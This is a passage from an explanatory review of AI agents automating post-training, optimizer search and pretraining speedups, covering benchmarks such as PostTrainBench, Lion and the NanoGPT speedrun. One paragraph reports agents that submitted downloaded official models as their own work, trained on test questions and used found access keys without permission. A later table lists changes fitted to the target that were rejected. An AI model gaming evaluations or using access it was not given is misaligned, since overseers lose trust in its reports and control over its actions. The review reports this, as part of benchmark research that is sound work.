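The agents also adapted little to the model they were training. Wang and colleagues measured the overlap between the datasets chosen in two runs by dividing the number chosen in both runs by the number chosen in either. The overlap was 0.24 for two runs by the same agent and 0.07 for runs by different agents. Runs by the same agent overlapped no more when they trained the same model than when they trained different ones. Each agent seems to favour certain datasets, and it added fewer new ones with every round.

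### A free choice of method

The three benchmarks above compare the agents' data mainly with an untrained model or with acceptance criteria, not with datasets that experts made for the same purpose. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) does compare agents' work with that of humans, but for all of post-training, not just the data. An agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100 processor, and can use any data and any training method. *PostTrainBench* combines four base models with seven benchmarks and compares the results with the developers' official post-trained versions of the models.

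In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 was asked to improve Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, at writing Python functions. The model initially scored zero on the test. Claude downloaded a public dataset, filtered out text that resembled the test and began training on about 203,000 examples. Training hit a time limit after nearly six hours, with 38% of the work done. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples, and the resulting model solved 28.7% of the test problems. A final training run with 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%.

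Scores have risen quickly since Rank and colleagues published their first results in March 2026. The later figures below are from *TrainExplorer* (2026), which describes an agent system of the same name:

| System | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| Base models, question only | 7.5 |
| Base models, with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6, March | 23.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 27.2 |
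| Claude Code with Kimi K3 | 32.0 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.2 |
| TrainExplorer with GLM-5.2 | 39.0 |
| Developers' official versions | 51.1 |

Much of the early gain came from teaching the models to answer in the right form. Under the benchmark's weighting, about a quarter of Opus 4.6's advantage over the base models comes from GPQA, where the average rose from 8.5% to 25.5%, and random guessing would score 25%. A little over a third comes from function calling, which requires a tool call in an exact format. Scores there rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. The newer results are harder to explain this way. TrainExplorer's models average 78% on school mathematics and 59% on programming, while the base models reach 45% and 32% with worked examples in the prompt.

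Agents have beaten the official versions in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to 89% on function calling, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Rank and colleagues point out that the agent had only one test to optimize for, while Google was building a general assistant. But the official versions typically took thousands of processor hours. So agents can beat experts' general-purpose training on a narrow target, but nobody has shown that they make better data than experts given the same target and budget.

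### Which changes helped most?

Starting from a better model would be the most effective change, but the rules forbid it. Some agents tried anyway by downloading an official version and submitting it as their own work. Others trained on the test questions or used access keys they had found to generate data without permission. A judge model checks for data contamination and swapped models, and any run it catches gets the base model's score.

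*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes what successful agents did within the rules. Early gains typically came from correcting the output format and teaching the model to stop, which depends on how the training handles the token that marks the end of a text. Updating all the weights often worked better here than LoRA. The next gains came from the choice of dataset, and later ones from filtering it and continuing training at a lower learning rate. For creative writing and health advice, large gains often depended on distillation from a stronger model. This order suggests that data matters a great deal once the basics work, but the paper doesn't measure how much of the gain comes from data.

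They also trained models to do the agent's job. They turned research papers and existing tests into 281 post-training tasks, had frontier models work on them, and kept 324 sessions in which the agent worked sensibly and the target model improved. Fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model on these sessions raised its PostTrainBench score from 13.1 to 30.0. Part of the gain came from getting better at running experiments. Before fine-tuning, the model completed at least one training run in 15 of the 28 settings, and afterwards it did so in all of them. The share of runs that improved on earlier results also rose, from 25% to 35%, so the model seems to have got better at choosing experiments too.

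*TrainExplorer* leaves the agent's model unchanged and organizes its work. One component draws up candidate strategies from a library of over 300 papers, and each experiment then changes either the data processing or the training, but not both. With GLM-5.2 as the underlying model, TrainExplorer scored 7.3 points higher than Claude Code. In tests on one base model, removing the library lowered the score by 5.3 points, and removing the rule against changing both lowered it by 3.6. Claude Code changed its data source or training objective between consecutive runs only 9.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for TrainExplorer, so ordinary agents mostly refine their first idea. Experiments that follow the rule could be used to separate data gains from training gains, but the published results don't total the two separately.

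Some of the improvement these systems make seems to come from human know-how. In *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026), an agent working alone closed 48.6% of the gap between a base model and its official version, averaged over three benchmarks. It closed 75.1% when it also had a journal of its experiments, a second agent to diagnose each trained model, and a library of recipes and known pitfalls from common training software.

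### Stronger teachers and no second generation

All of these experiments are small fine-tuning runs. An agent in ParetoRSI-Gym could train on at most 75 million tokens over five rounds, and the largest model trained in the four main benchmarks had 35 billion parameters. Choosing pretraining data is a different job, because one attempt can cost millions of dollars and an agent can't try five versions in a day.

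The source of the data is a bigger problem for self-improvement. In RSIBench-Data, Claude Opus 4.8 supplied the reasoning and tool-use records that the target model trained on, whichever agent was in charge. The gains therefore include distillation from a much stronger model, which wouldn't help a laboratory improve its best model. Verified data could replace the stronger model's output, but these scores don't show how far agents would get with verified data alone.

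In one experiment closer to self-improvement, Meng and colleagues had an agent running Kimi K2.6 try to improve Kimi K2.6 on SWE-bench Pro. The original model scored 33%. The first version the agent tested scored 8%, because the agent's conversion program had dropped the results of tool calls from the training examples. Fixing this raised the score to 21%. To check whether training itself lowered the score, the agent then trained a version on a single 39-token example with a negligible learning rate. This version should have been almost identical to the original model, but it scored 22%, which was still the highest score of any version in the run. Some of the drop may therefore have come from noise or from the way the adapted model was run, rather than from the data. Even with Opus 4.8 supplying examples, no version matched the original model.

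None of these experiments tests a second generation, in which the improved model, as the agent, prepares data for the next model. Gao and colleagues have most of what such a test needs, since their trained model is better than its predecessor at training other models. So far they have used it only to train smaller models, and they leave training its own successor to future work.

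## Which training algorithms has automated search found?

Researchers used programs to search for better learning rules years before language models could run experiments. Some of these searches found rules that train real models well, and since 2024 language models have begun proposing candidate rules. But most of the reported gains come from small models, and few have held up when compared with a well-tuned standard method.

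### Starting from school mathematics

A search for a learning rule needs a space of possible programs, a quick training task to test them on, a way of choosing which ones to develop further, and a check that the results hold on larger models. A wide space may contain rules that nobody has thought of, but nearly all of its programs are useless. Using a quick task lets the search test many programs, but the winner may do well only because of some peculiarity of that task.

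*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) searched an extremely wide space of algorithms. Each candidate was a complete learning program, with one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to update the memory after seeing the right answer. The programs could combine 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of secondary school. These excluded derivatives and anything specific to machine learning, so the search had to discover even gradient descent.

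The search worked by evolution, starting from a population of empty programs. In each round it picked a few programs at random, copied the best one and made a random change to the copy, such as adding, deleting or altering an instruction. The copy then replaced the oldest program in the population. Even for fitting a straight-line relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat a hand-written one. Evolution found such programs five times as often, and on harder tasks random search found none.

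The test tasks strongly influenced what evolution found. In one experiment, the programs had to reproduce the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. When there was only one network, evolution produced a program that contained the network's weights as constants. With 100 different networks this no longer worked, and evolution found backpropagation, the standard way to compute a neural network's gradients. The team had made the search easier by allowing only the operations that such networks need.

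With the full set of operations, Real and colleagues searched for programs that tell two kinds of small photograph apart. The best one scored 84.06%, compared with 82.22% for a simple two-layer neural network, averaged over five random seeds. It added noise to its inputs, normalized its gradients and accumulated its weights during training. Researchers had already developed versions of all these techniques, so the search rediscovered decades of human work without going beyond it. The program space also couldn't express the convolutions that good image models used at the time.

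### From AdamW to Lion

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, searched for something more useful by looking only at the update rule. Their search, run mostly at Google, started from AdamW, the version of Adam that includes weight decay. Leaving out a small correction for the first steps, AdamW's update is

m_t = β₁ · m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) · g_t

v_t = β₂ · v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) · g_t²

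θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η · (m_t/(√v_t + ε) + λ · θ_{t−1})

where g is the gradient, m and v are Adam's two running averages, λ sets the weight decay and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Candidates could combine 45 mathematical functions in any order, and each test took at most 20 minutes on one of Google's TPU chips. A single search produced 200,000 to 300,000 programs but tested only a tenth of them, because most were equivalent to earlier ones. The whole effort took about 3,000 chip-days. The team also gave four times the compute to a random search and to a search that could change only AdamW's hyperparameters. The evolutionary search clearly beat both, so its gains came from more than hyperparameter tuning.

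Many of the programs that scored best in a search did well only on its small task. As a search went on, its best program often kept improving on the small task while getting worse on one about 500 times larger. Chen and colleagues therefore tested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times larger than the search task, and dropped those that failed to beat the baseline. The models they wanted to train needed over 10,000 times the compute of the search task.

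The rule they chose is called Lion:

c_t = β₁ · m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁) · g_t

θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η · (sign(c_t) + λ · θ_{t−1})

m_t = β₂ · m_{t−1} + (1 − β₂) · g_t

The sign function returns +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by exactly η at each step. AdamW's steps can be much smaller. If a weight's gradient alternates between 1 and −0.8, AdamW's average of the gradients is small compared with their typical size, and with its usual settings it moves the weight by about 0.11η per step. Lion therefore needs a smaller learning rate, which was a tenth of AdamW's in the settings the team lists. Lion also saves memory by storing one running average instead of two.

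People helped turn the search's output into this rule. Software first removed instructions that had no effect, which made up about 70% of a typical program late in a search. The team then deleted an arcsine and a clipping step after finding that this didn't hurt results, and recognized that dividing m by √(m²) gives the sign of m. They also merged two averaging steps into one. With the program's exact constants, 0.899 and 1.109, the merged step keeps 0.997 of the old average each time. Rounding them to 0.9 and 1.1 gives 0.99, which became Lion's default for β₂. Old gradients therefore lose influence about three times as fast in Lion as in the program the search produced.

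Lion's best results were on images. It raised the accuracy of one standard model, trained without strong data augmentation, from 75.5% to 77.4%, averaged over three runs. On a large Google image collection, it matched AdamW's accuracy with as little as a fifth of the compute. The evidence for language models was weaker. On two small text collections, Lion trained models up to twice as fast as AdamW. But when the team trained models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, those trained with Lion had the same perplexity as those trained with the standard optimizer Adafactor. Average test scores were slightly higher with Lion, though the team considers perplexity arguably more reliable.

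Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their program space favoured rules similar to existing ones. It also lacked the functions needed to build Shampoo, an optimizer that treats a weight matrix as a whole instead of adjusting each number separately. The line of work that includes Shampoo later led researchers to Muon, so the search had little chance of finding the family of optimizers that now performs best.

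A later evolutionary search, *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), also arrived at sign-based updates, combined with Adam's adaptive scaling. This is some evidence that the sign idea is not a fluke of one search. However, the search tested candidates on runs of only 500 steps, and the winning rule gives more weight to recent gradients than Adam does, which may help mainly in short runs. Training length strongly affected the results of the earlier *AutoML-Zero* search. A gradually falling learning rate evolved in all 30 repeats of the experiment when programs had only ten passes over the data, but in only 3 of 30 when they had 100.

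### A network that teaches agents to play

A learning rule can also be a neural network. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind used this approach for game-playing agents in *Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025. Each agent outputs the probabilities of its possible moves and several predictions whose meaning nobody fixes in advance. A second network, the meta-network, takes in a stretch of the agent's experience, including its outputs and rewards, and produces targets for the move probabilities and each prediction. The agent then changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to these targets.

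The meta-network therefore replaces the formula that a researcher would usually write. Oh's team trained it on the experience of many agents in many games, changing its weights so that agents following its targets would earn more reward. The resulting rule did better than hand-designed ones on Atari games, a standard test, and beat several leading methods on games that weren't used to discover it.

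This is stronger evidence of transfer than earlier learned optimizers provided. Chen and colleagues note that networks trained to produce weight updates on small tasks work poorly on much larger models and longer training runs. This is partly why they searched for short programs that people can read and simplify. The *Nature* result concerns agents that learn to play games, so it doesn't show that a learned rule would improve large language model training.

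### Language models as proposers

Most random changes to a program break it or do nothing, so they are an inefficient way to search for better programs. A language model can suggest changes based on what its training data contains about optimization. An early example was DiscoPOP, which Chris Lu and colleagues presented in 2024. They had a language model write new loss functions for preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one better than the other. After each test, they gave the language model the result and it proposed another loss. The best one blended two familiar losses, logistic and exponential, in proportions that depended on how strongly the trained model already favoured one answer.

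*From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to GRPO. In its system, POISE, Google's Gemini 3 Pro proposes a change to the algorithm, writes the code and interprets the training curves. It also records why the change seemed to help or fail, and can use these notes in later proposals. Each candidate trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5,000 mathematics problems, with the learning rate, batch size and number of passes fixed. Because every test was a full training run, the system tried only 63 variants, whereas each search that led to Lion tested tens of thousands of programs.

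GRPO's usual score for an attempt is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ)/σ

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, μ is the group's average reward and σ is the standard deviation. The best variant, called VM-AV-GRPO, calculates these statistics only from attempts in a valid format and gives invalid ones a fixed penalty. To see why this could help, take eight attempts of which one is correct, five are wrong and two are invalid, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1. The average is −0.125, so the five wrong answers count as better than average and training makes them more likely. Among the six valid attempts the average is 0.17, and the wrong answers become less likely.

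Xia and colleagues also credit "analytic-variance scaling", which they introduced in the variant's immediate predecessor, AV-GRPO. It replaces σ with the square root of the average squared reward minus μ². But that is just another way of writing the standard deviation:

(1/G) Σ (rᵢ − μ)² = (1/G) Σ rᵢ² − μ²

where G is the number of attempts in the group. The change does matter in relation to AV-GRPO's own predecessor, which had used one scale for a whole batch, but it mostly brings the formula back to GRPO's. AV-GRPO's gain of 3.1 points over GRPO must therefore come from something else, such as its minimum value for σ, its stricter penalty for bad formatting and its other altered settings, or from chance. Xia and colleagues do warn that the gain reflects several changes made together.

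The final result could well be due to chance too. VM-AV-GRPO scored 52.5 on a weighted average of six mathematics tests, compared with 47.8 for GRPO. Over 70% of this gain comes from one test, AIME 2025, where the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%, a difference of five problems out of 30. Xia and colleagues report no repeat runs with different random seeds, and they picked the winner using the same scores they report. If repeat runs of one algorithm varied with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 63 equally good variants would score nearly 5 points above their average by luck alone.

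The same problem affects the search's evidence about which candidates to develop. In 11 of 21 rounds, the candidate with the strongest later descendant was not the one with the highest score. VM-AV-GRPO itself descends from a variant that scored only 44.2. Xia and colleagues take this as support for keeping weak candidates with potential, but the same pattern would appear if the scores were mostly noise.

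One side experiment shows that plain instructions can at least steer such a search. When the team told the system to favour shorter answers, four of ten new variants gave shorter answers than GRPO and scored higher. The best of these cut the average length by 29% and raised the score to 51.7, again in single runs.

### A refinement of Muon

The most relevant search for pretraining is *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which looks for new optimizers. In four separate roles, language models suggest a hypothesis, turn it into candidate rules, compile and test them, and review the results. The candidates must be written in a small language made for optimizers, and a compiler rejects impossible ones before they use any training time. If the search gets stuck, the system can add simple new operations to the language. Promising rules are tested on increasingly large models, from 50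 million to 514 million parameters.

The chosen rule, RS-MR, refines Muon. It scales the rows of the averaged gradient matrix to equal size before applying Muon's evening-out step. It then divides the matrix into blocks and takes smaller steps in blocks where the current gradient disagrees with the average of past ones or with the proposed update. Like Muon in this set-up, it updates only the matrices inside the Transformer, and AdamW updates the remaining weights.

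Li and colleagues tested the finished rule on a nanochat model with 1.1 billion parameters, trained on 3.15 billion tokens. Lower scores are better:

| Optimizer | Loss on held-out text (bits per byte) | Memory for running averages (MB) |
|---|---|---|
| RS-MR | 0.7984 | 1,913 |
| Muon | 0.8029 | 1,906 |
| AdamW | 0.8984 | 3,812 |
| Lion | 0.9201 | 1,906 |

The improvement over Muon is 0.57%. Assuming the corrected Chinchilla constants and about 4.5 bytes per token, this equals the gain from roughly 6% more training text. RS-MR was ahead at every check during training, and nine other rules from the search also beat Muon, so a lucky run of RS-MR is a less likely explanation. But all ten rules were compared with the same single Muon result, and Li and colleagues report neither repeat runs nor any tuning of Muon for this test. If Muon's settings were slightly off, all ten comparisons would be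 biased in the same direction.

It is also unclear how much the four roles contributed. According to an appendix, the ten best rules, including RS-MR, came from OpenEvolve, an open-source program for evolving code with language models. The paper doesn't separate OpenEvolve's contribution from that of the rest of the system.

### Do the gains survive better comparisons?

The gap between Muon and AdamW in that table is suspiciously large. By the same rough calculation, AdamW would have needed over four times as much text to match Muon, far more than careful comparisons have found. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, tested AdamW and ten alternatives on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer's hyperparameters one at a time, as Kim and colleagues did, then used the results to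 predict good settings for the largest.

Papers on new optimizers typically claim that they train a model 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Wen and colleagues found that raising only the learning rate in a widely copied GPT-3 recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. Compared with a well-tuned AdamW, no alternative they tested cut the training tokens needed by more than a factor of 1.4. Comparisons that use the same settings for every optimizer are also unfair, because the best settings differ. Lion, for example, worked best with about six times AdamW's weight decay.

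Lion was no better than AdamW in most of these tests. It needed up to 5% more tokens to reach the same loss, and its disadvantage grew with model size. It still used less memory, so the search found something useful, but not a faster way to train language models. The best optimizers were Muon and other human-designed methods that treat weight matrices as a whole.

Even their advantage shrank in larger models. Muon's compute multiplier fell from about 1.4 at the smallest size to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon no longer improved scores on other tests. Extrapolating from fitted curves, Wen and colleagues predict that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and Chinchilla's ratio of tokens to parameters, but the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 chose a version of Muon. At about the same time, Semenov and colleagues published a study that ranked the optimizers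 differently, which Wen and colleagues think was mainly because it used smaller batches.

Their results also show that an automated search may choose the wrong rule if it stops its tests early, because the ranking of optimizers can change several times during a run as the learning rate falls. The best optimizer also depends on the amount of training text relative to the model's size. Muon performed best at up to four times Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but two other matrix-based methods did better at eight times or more. RS-MR's final test used only about three tokens per parameter, so it provides little evidence about the long training runs that developers now favour.

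Of these algorithms, Lion has the best-documented practical use. Chen and colleagues report that Google has used it in production for the model that predicts clicks on search ads. None of the papers on these searches reports that a machine-found rule was used to train a frontier language model. Wen and colleagues named only one notable case of a new optimizer being used in real large-scale pretraining, Kimi K2's version of Muon, which humans invented. Closed laboratories rarely publish their training algorithms, so they could be using machine-found rules without outsiders knowing.

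## When AI agents speed up pretraining, do they invent or tune?

Researchers have also given language-model agents a whole pretraining script, instead of just an update rule or a loss, and let them change almost anything in it. The agents have made training measurably faster, mostly by adjusting numbers, fixing oversights and applying techniques people had already published. Human experts do a lot of this too, but they have also invented new mechanisms, which agents have rarely done in published experiments.

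### Seven hundred experiments in two days

Karpathy's autoresearch gives an agent one file to edit, one number to improve and a fixed time limit for each experiment (Kahn 2026, *‘The Karpathy Loop’*). The file is a 630-line training script. The agent changes the script, trains a small model for five minutes and measures the loss on held-out text. It keeps the change if the loss has fallen and otherwise restores the previous version. This allows about 12 experiments an hour on one processor, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*.

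gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that Karpathy let an agent work for about two days on a 12-layer nanochat model, where it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. He then applied all of them to a 24-layer model, and the training time needed to match GPT-2 fell by 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, an average of about 0.6% per change. Matching GPT-2 means beating its score of 0.2565 on CORE, a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, according to the nanochat documentation. The total gain is unlikely to be luck, because the final check used a larger model and a different measure from the search. But the check tested the 20 changes together, so it could not identify any that were kept only because of a lucky run, and a rule that keeps anything with a lower loss will keep some of those.

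*Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (The Bitcoin Street Journal, 2026) describes two of the known changes as fixes for oversights. Karpathy had left out a scaling factor in the attention mechanism that affects how strongly the model concentrates on the most relevant tokens. He had also applied no regularization, a penalty on large weights, to the value embeddings, extra vectors that feed information about each token directly into the attention layers. Both fixes were well known, but nobody had noticed that nanochat lacked them.

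Hyperparameters made up much of the rest. Karpathy has said that without more specific instructions, the agent tends towards something like hyperparameter tuning. For a second round, he told it to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, and the time fell further, to about 1.65 hours. The agent again did a lot of tuning, but it also wrote code for two mechanisms from the speedrun that were new to nanochat. The smear gate mixes some of the previous token's representation into each token's, and the backout connection lets the model subtract an earlier layer's output before making its prediction.

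### Fourteen settings against a free hand

Critics quoted by Kahn said Karpathy had merely rediscovered AutoML, a family of older methods that automatically search for good architectures and settings. Karpathy replied that an agent that writes arbitrary code and learns from its experiments is far more powerful. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on the autoresearch task.

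The researchers took 14 hyperparameters from the training script, including the model's depth, the batch size, four learning rates and the weight decay, and set a permitted range for each. Every method got 24 hours of training time, divided into five-minute runs of a model with about 50 million parameters. The 24 hours didn't include the language models' inference time. The researchers repeated each search with three random seeds.

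Two of the classical methods were TPE and CMA-ES. TPE sorts past trials into good and bad ones, estimates which settings are typical of each group, and tries more of those typical of the good group. CMA-ES draws settings from a bell curve in many dimensions, then shifts and reshapes the curve towards the settings that worked. These are the average best losses, where lower is better:

| Method | What it could change | Loss (bits per byte) |
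|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES with advice from Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Agent with Claude Opus 4.6 | Any code | 0.9770 |
| CMA-ES | 14 settings | 0.9785 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Any code | 0.9814 |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Karpathy's starting script | Nothing | 0.991 |

The agent restricted to the 14 settings barely improved on the starting script and did worse than random search. It made tiny changes from one trial to the next and stayed close to where it began. Other language-model methods tried a wider range of settings but kept running out of memory. One of them ran out in 48% of its trials, compared with 11% for TPE, even though it was shown which earlier trials had failed.

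With free access to the code, the Opus agent did about as well as TPE. The difference of 0.0002 is much smaller than the variation between repeat runs, although Ferreira and colleagues say the agent "still falls short". Even a tie is a poor result for the agent, because it could have rewritten the optimizer or the architecture, yet after about 300 attempts it had gained no more than a good search over 14 settings. The experiment doesn't fully test Karpathy's claim, since these agents had no tools or internet access.

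The best method, Centaur, combines CMA-ES with a language model. In 30% of trials, CMA-ES passes its proposed settings and current bell curve to the model, which can replace the proposal. In one case the model changed a batch size from 61 to 64, which suits the hardware better, using information CMA-ES doesn't have. Ferreira and colleagues attribute the best score to Opus 4.6's better suggestions. But a Qwen model with just 0.8 billion parameters reached 0.9744 when it advised on only 10% of trials, though in just two runs, so the task may not need much expertise. When the language model decided 80% of the time, the results were worse than with CMA-ES alone.

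### What people contributed to the speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun, the race to train a small model to a loss of 3.28, shows what human experts do with a similar task. From May 2024 to March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, traced the idea behind each record in *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT*, published in April 2026. It used Claude Code to help with the classification, so the boundaries are approximate:

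| Origin of the idea | Example | Combined speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or library | FlashAttention 3, faster code for attention | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work | Skip connections arranged as in image models | 3.0-fold |
| Invented for the speedrun | The Muon optimizer | 1.6-fold |

The three factors multiply to roughly the total gain. On a logarithmic scale, inventions account for about a seventh of it, and Muon makes up about half of that share. So the people who set these records mostly borrowed existing ideas, as the agents do.

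They borrowed less as time went on. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but a third of the later records were inventions. METR (2026) later used a language model to estimate the work behind each record, and found that an imported change took about two hours for every 1% of training time saved, while an invented one took about eight times as long. Imports appear to take less work because the two hours exclude the work of the researchers who developed the technique. If contestants used up the existing literature, they would have to do that work themselves.

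By April 2026, four of the 77 records were credited to an AI agent together with a human. Hiverge's agent distributed work better across the processors and adjusted the gates on some skip connections. Locus, from the company Intology, combined the steps for computing the loss into one faster program, and Aster improved how such programs access memory. Station, from Dualverse AI, raised the minimum learning rate and started training on shorter sequences. It also found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting for the attention window, a bug people had missed for months.

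METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate and as imported or adapted. It warns against reading much into this, because recent human records often look similar. Even if agents invented as often as people did in the later records, there would be about a 20% chance that four agent records included no invention. It is also unclear how much the human partners contributed, how many attempts failed and how much computation the agents used.

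### Ten thousand dollars per agent

In July 2026 METR reported an experiment that avoids some of these problems. Agents running six different models started from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 and use 32 H100 processors for up to five days. METR then reran every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains reported by agents running GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared, so they had been noise. The reruns confirmed that Opus 4.8 had cut the training time by about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 by about 1%.

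METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which of the changes he would accept. The savings in this table come from the agents' own tests, so they add up to more than the confirmed totals:

| Change | Model | Saving | Kind of change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps, with a larger share on long texts | Opus 4.8 | 0.6–0.8% | Tuning | Accept |
| Shorter attention window in the last stage | Opus 4.8 | 0.6% | Tuning | Accept, but less general |
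| Training past the planned end until the loss touches the target | Opus 4.8 | 0.55% | Fitted to the target | Reject |
| Averaging the output layer's weights over recent steps | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Known technique | Accept |
| Freezing some layers just before the target | GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | Fitted to the target | Reject |
| Faster loading of the training text | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | Systems engineering | Accept |

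The maintainer liked the faster loading best, and GPT-5.5 had found it sensibly, by measuring how long each part of a training step took. But he described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would help little with other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly new combinations of the same few settings. METR estimated that about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's was good enough to accept.

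To compare this with human work, METR interviewed two people who had set many records and combined their answers with the language model's estimates. A saving of 1% took about 16 hours of work, or $2,500 at $150 an hour. At that rate, $10,000 of human work would save about 4%. METR then calculated each agent's "expenditure horizon", the budget above which a human starts to achieve a larger saving than the agent. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

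The dollar figures are uncertain. Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120 if a 1% saving costs $1,000 of human work, and rises to $14,400 if it costs $10,000. Experiments also made up 70 to 90% of most agents' costs, and METR thinks many of them were wasted because of its set-up. A less wasteful set-up would lower the agents' costs, but METR doubts that it would raise the maximum speed-up.

The interviews suggest that people work differently from agents. One contributor looked through the validation text and the model's weights for anything odd and formed a hypothesis before running experiments, usually on a single processor. Each of the two contributors had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one said that "the bottleneck was ideas, not compute". People also tune, and one record that saved 0.3% took about two days of work, nearly all of it on tuning.

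Intology reached a similar conclusion in *NanoGPT-Bench*, which tested Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch. The agents recovered 9.3% of the progress people had made on the same problems, and they used most of their compute to tune hyperparameters. Claude Code and autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often than Codex, but usually didn't implement them. Intology has an interest in this result because its Locus system competes with such general-purpose agents.

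An agent's starting point also affects how inventive it looks. METR's first trial runs began at record 12, from November 2024. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named value embeddings, which people had introduced in record 14. Someone who saw only the resulting code might have thought the agent had invented them. METR found no sign that the models had information about any records after the 78th, so the modest gains from starting at record 78 are better evidence of what the agents can discover.

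### Do teams of agents get further?

A single agent that keeps only immediate improvements can get stuck. In Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, nine agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 share a forum where they criticize one another's proposals before any training run starts. They also record failed ideas and form new teams when progress stops. On Karpathy's task, the group needed 34 experiments to reach a loss that autoresearch, using the same language model, reached in 65. In a second test, both systems started from a script that the group had already improved. The group found seven further improvements, while autoresearch found none in 100 experiments. The group repeated a run with a second seed before accepting any gain small enough to be noise.

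The final loss was 0.9730 bits per byte. Ferreira's hybrid reached 0.9739 by adjusting 14 settings, which suggests that tuning can produce most of this improvement. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different processors. Comparing by number of experiments also favors the group, because it leaves out the language-model time its nine agents spend on discussion.

Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, gave each agent a speciality, such as architecture, data or systems. One of their tasks was Parameter Golf, an OpenAI contest to train the best model that fits into 16 megabytes, in ten minutes on eight H100 processors. Starting from a public record of 1.0810 bits per byte, ten specialists reached 1.0722 after 900 trials, an improvement of 0.8%. Ning and colleagues also ran simpler versions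 of the system to see which features helped. After 200 trials, the specialists had improved the score by 0.73%, ten agents without specialities by 0.60%, a single agent by 0.52%, and agents without access to the log of earlier trials by 0.33%. Access to that log therefore seems to matter more than specialization, although each figure comes from a single search.

Their most impressive result is on a 12-layer nanochat model, whose CORE score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244 in 200 trials. Only five of the trials improved the score. CORE scores are noisy, according to the nanochat documentation, and the starting score comes from a single run, but a gain this large is unlikely to be noise alone.

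Ning and colleagues count 157 of their 1,197 trials, or 13%, as architecture work, including failures. They consider this a lower limit on changes that go beyond adjusting numbers, because other specialists sometimes rewrote parts of the program too. They conclude that the agents combined known techniques and proposed nothing as new as the Transformer was. Few human speedrunners would meet that standard either.

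### Better learning or faster machines?

An important step in the nanochat result was a speedup that had little to do with how the model learns. A systems agent found that the attention layers were using a slow method, and changed the pattern of attention windows so that faster code could handle them. Training time was fixed, so later agents could use the time saved to train on more text. The higher score therefore came partly from getting more computation out of the same processors, and a developer whose attention code was already fast would gain less.

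By contrast, the speedrun's overall gain seems to come mostly from doing less arithmetic, rather than doing it faster. In the essay *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach estimates how much arithmetic each record needed. By his estimates, faster execution has contributed a factor of only about 1.1 since 2024. The model's size hardly changed, so most of the saving must come from learning more from each token, or from using less arithmetic per token, for example with shorter attention windows.

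The factor of 1.1 must be a net figure, because two early systems improvements, better use of the eight processors and a newer version of PyTorch, together gave a factor of 1.27. Later changes may have cancelled some of this gain by making the arithmetic harder for the processors to do efficiently. The estimates are also rough, since Gundlach relied on Claude and Codex to work out the amount of arithmetic from the records.

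Two of the four records credited to agents, those of Locus and Aster, came entirely from making the program run faster, and Hiverge's came partly from that. This kind of work may suit agents because they can measure where the program spends its time and easily check that a faster version still computes the same thing. However, the hardware limits how large these gains can get.

### From 124 million parameters to a large model

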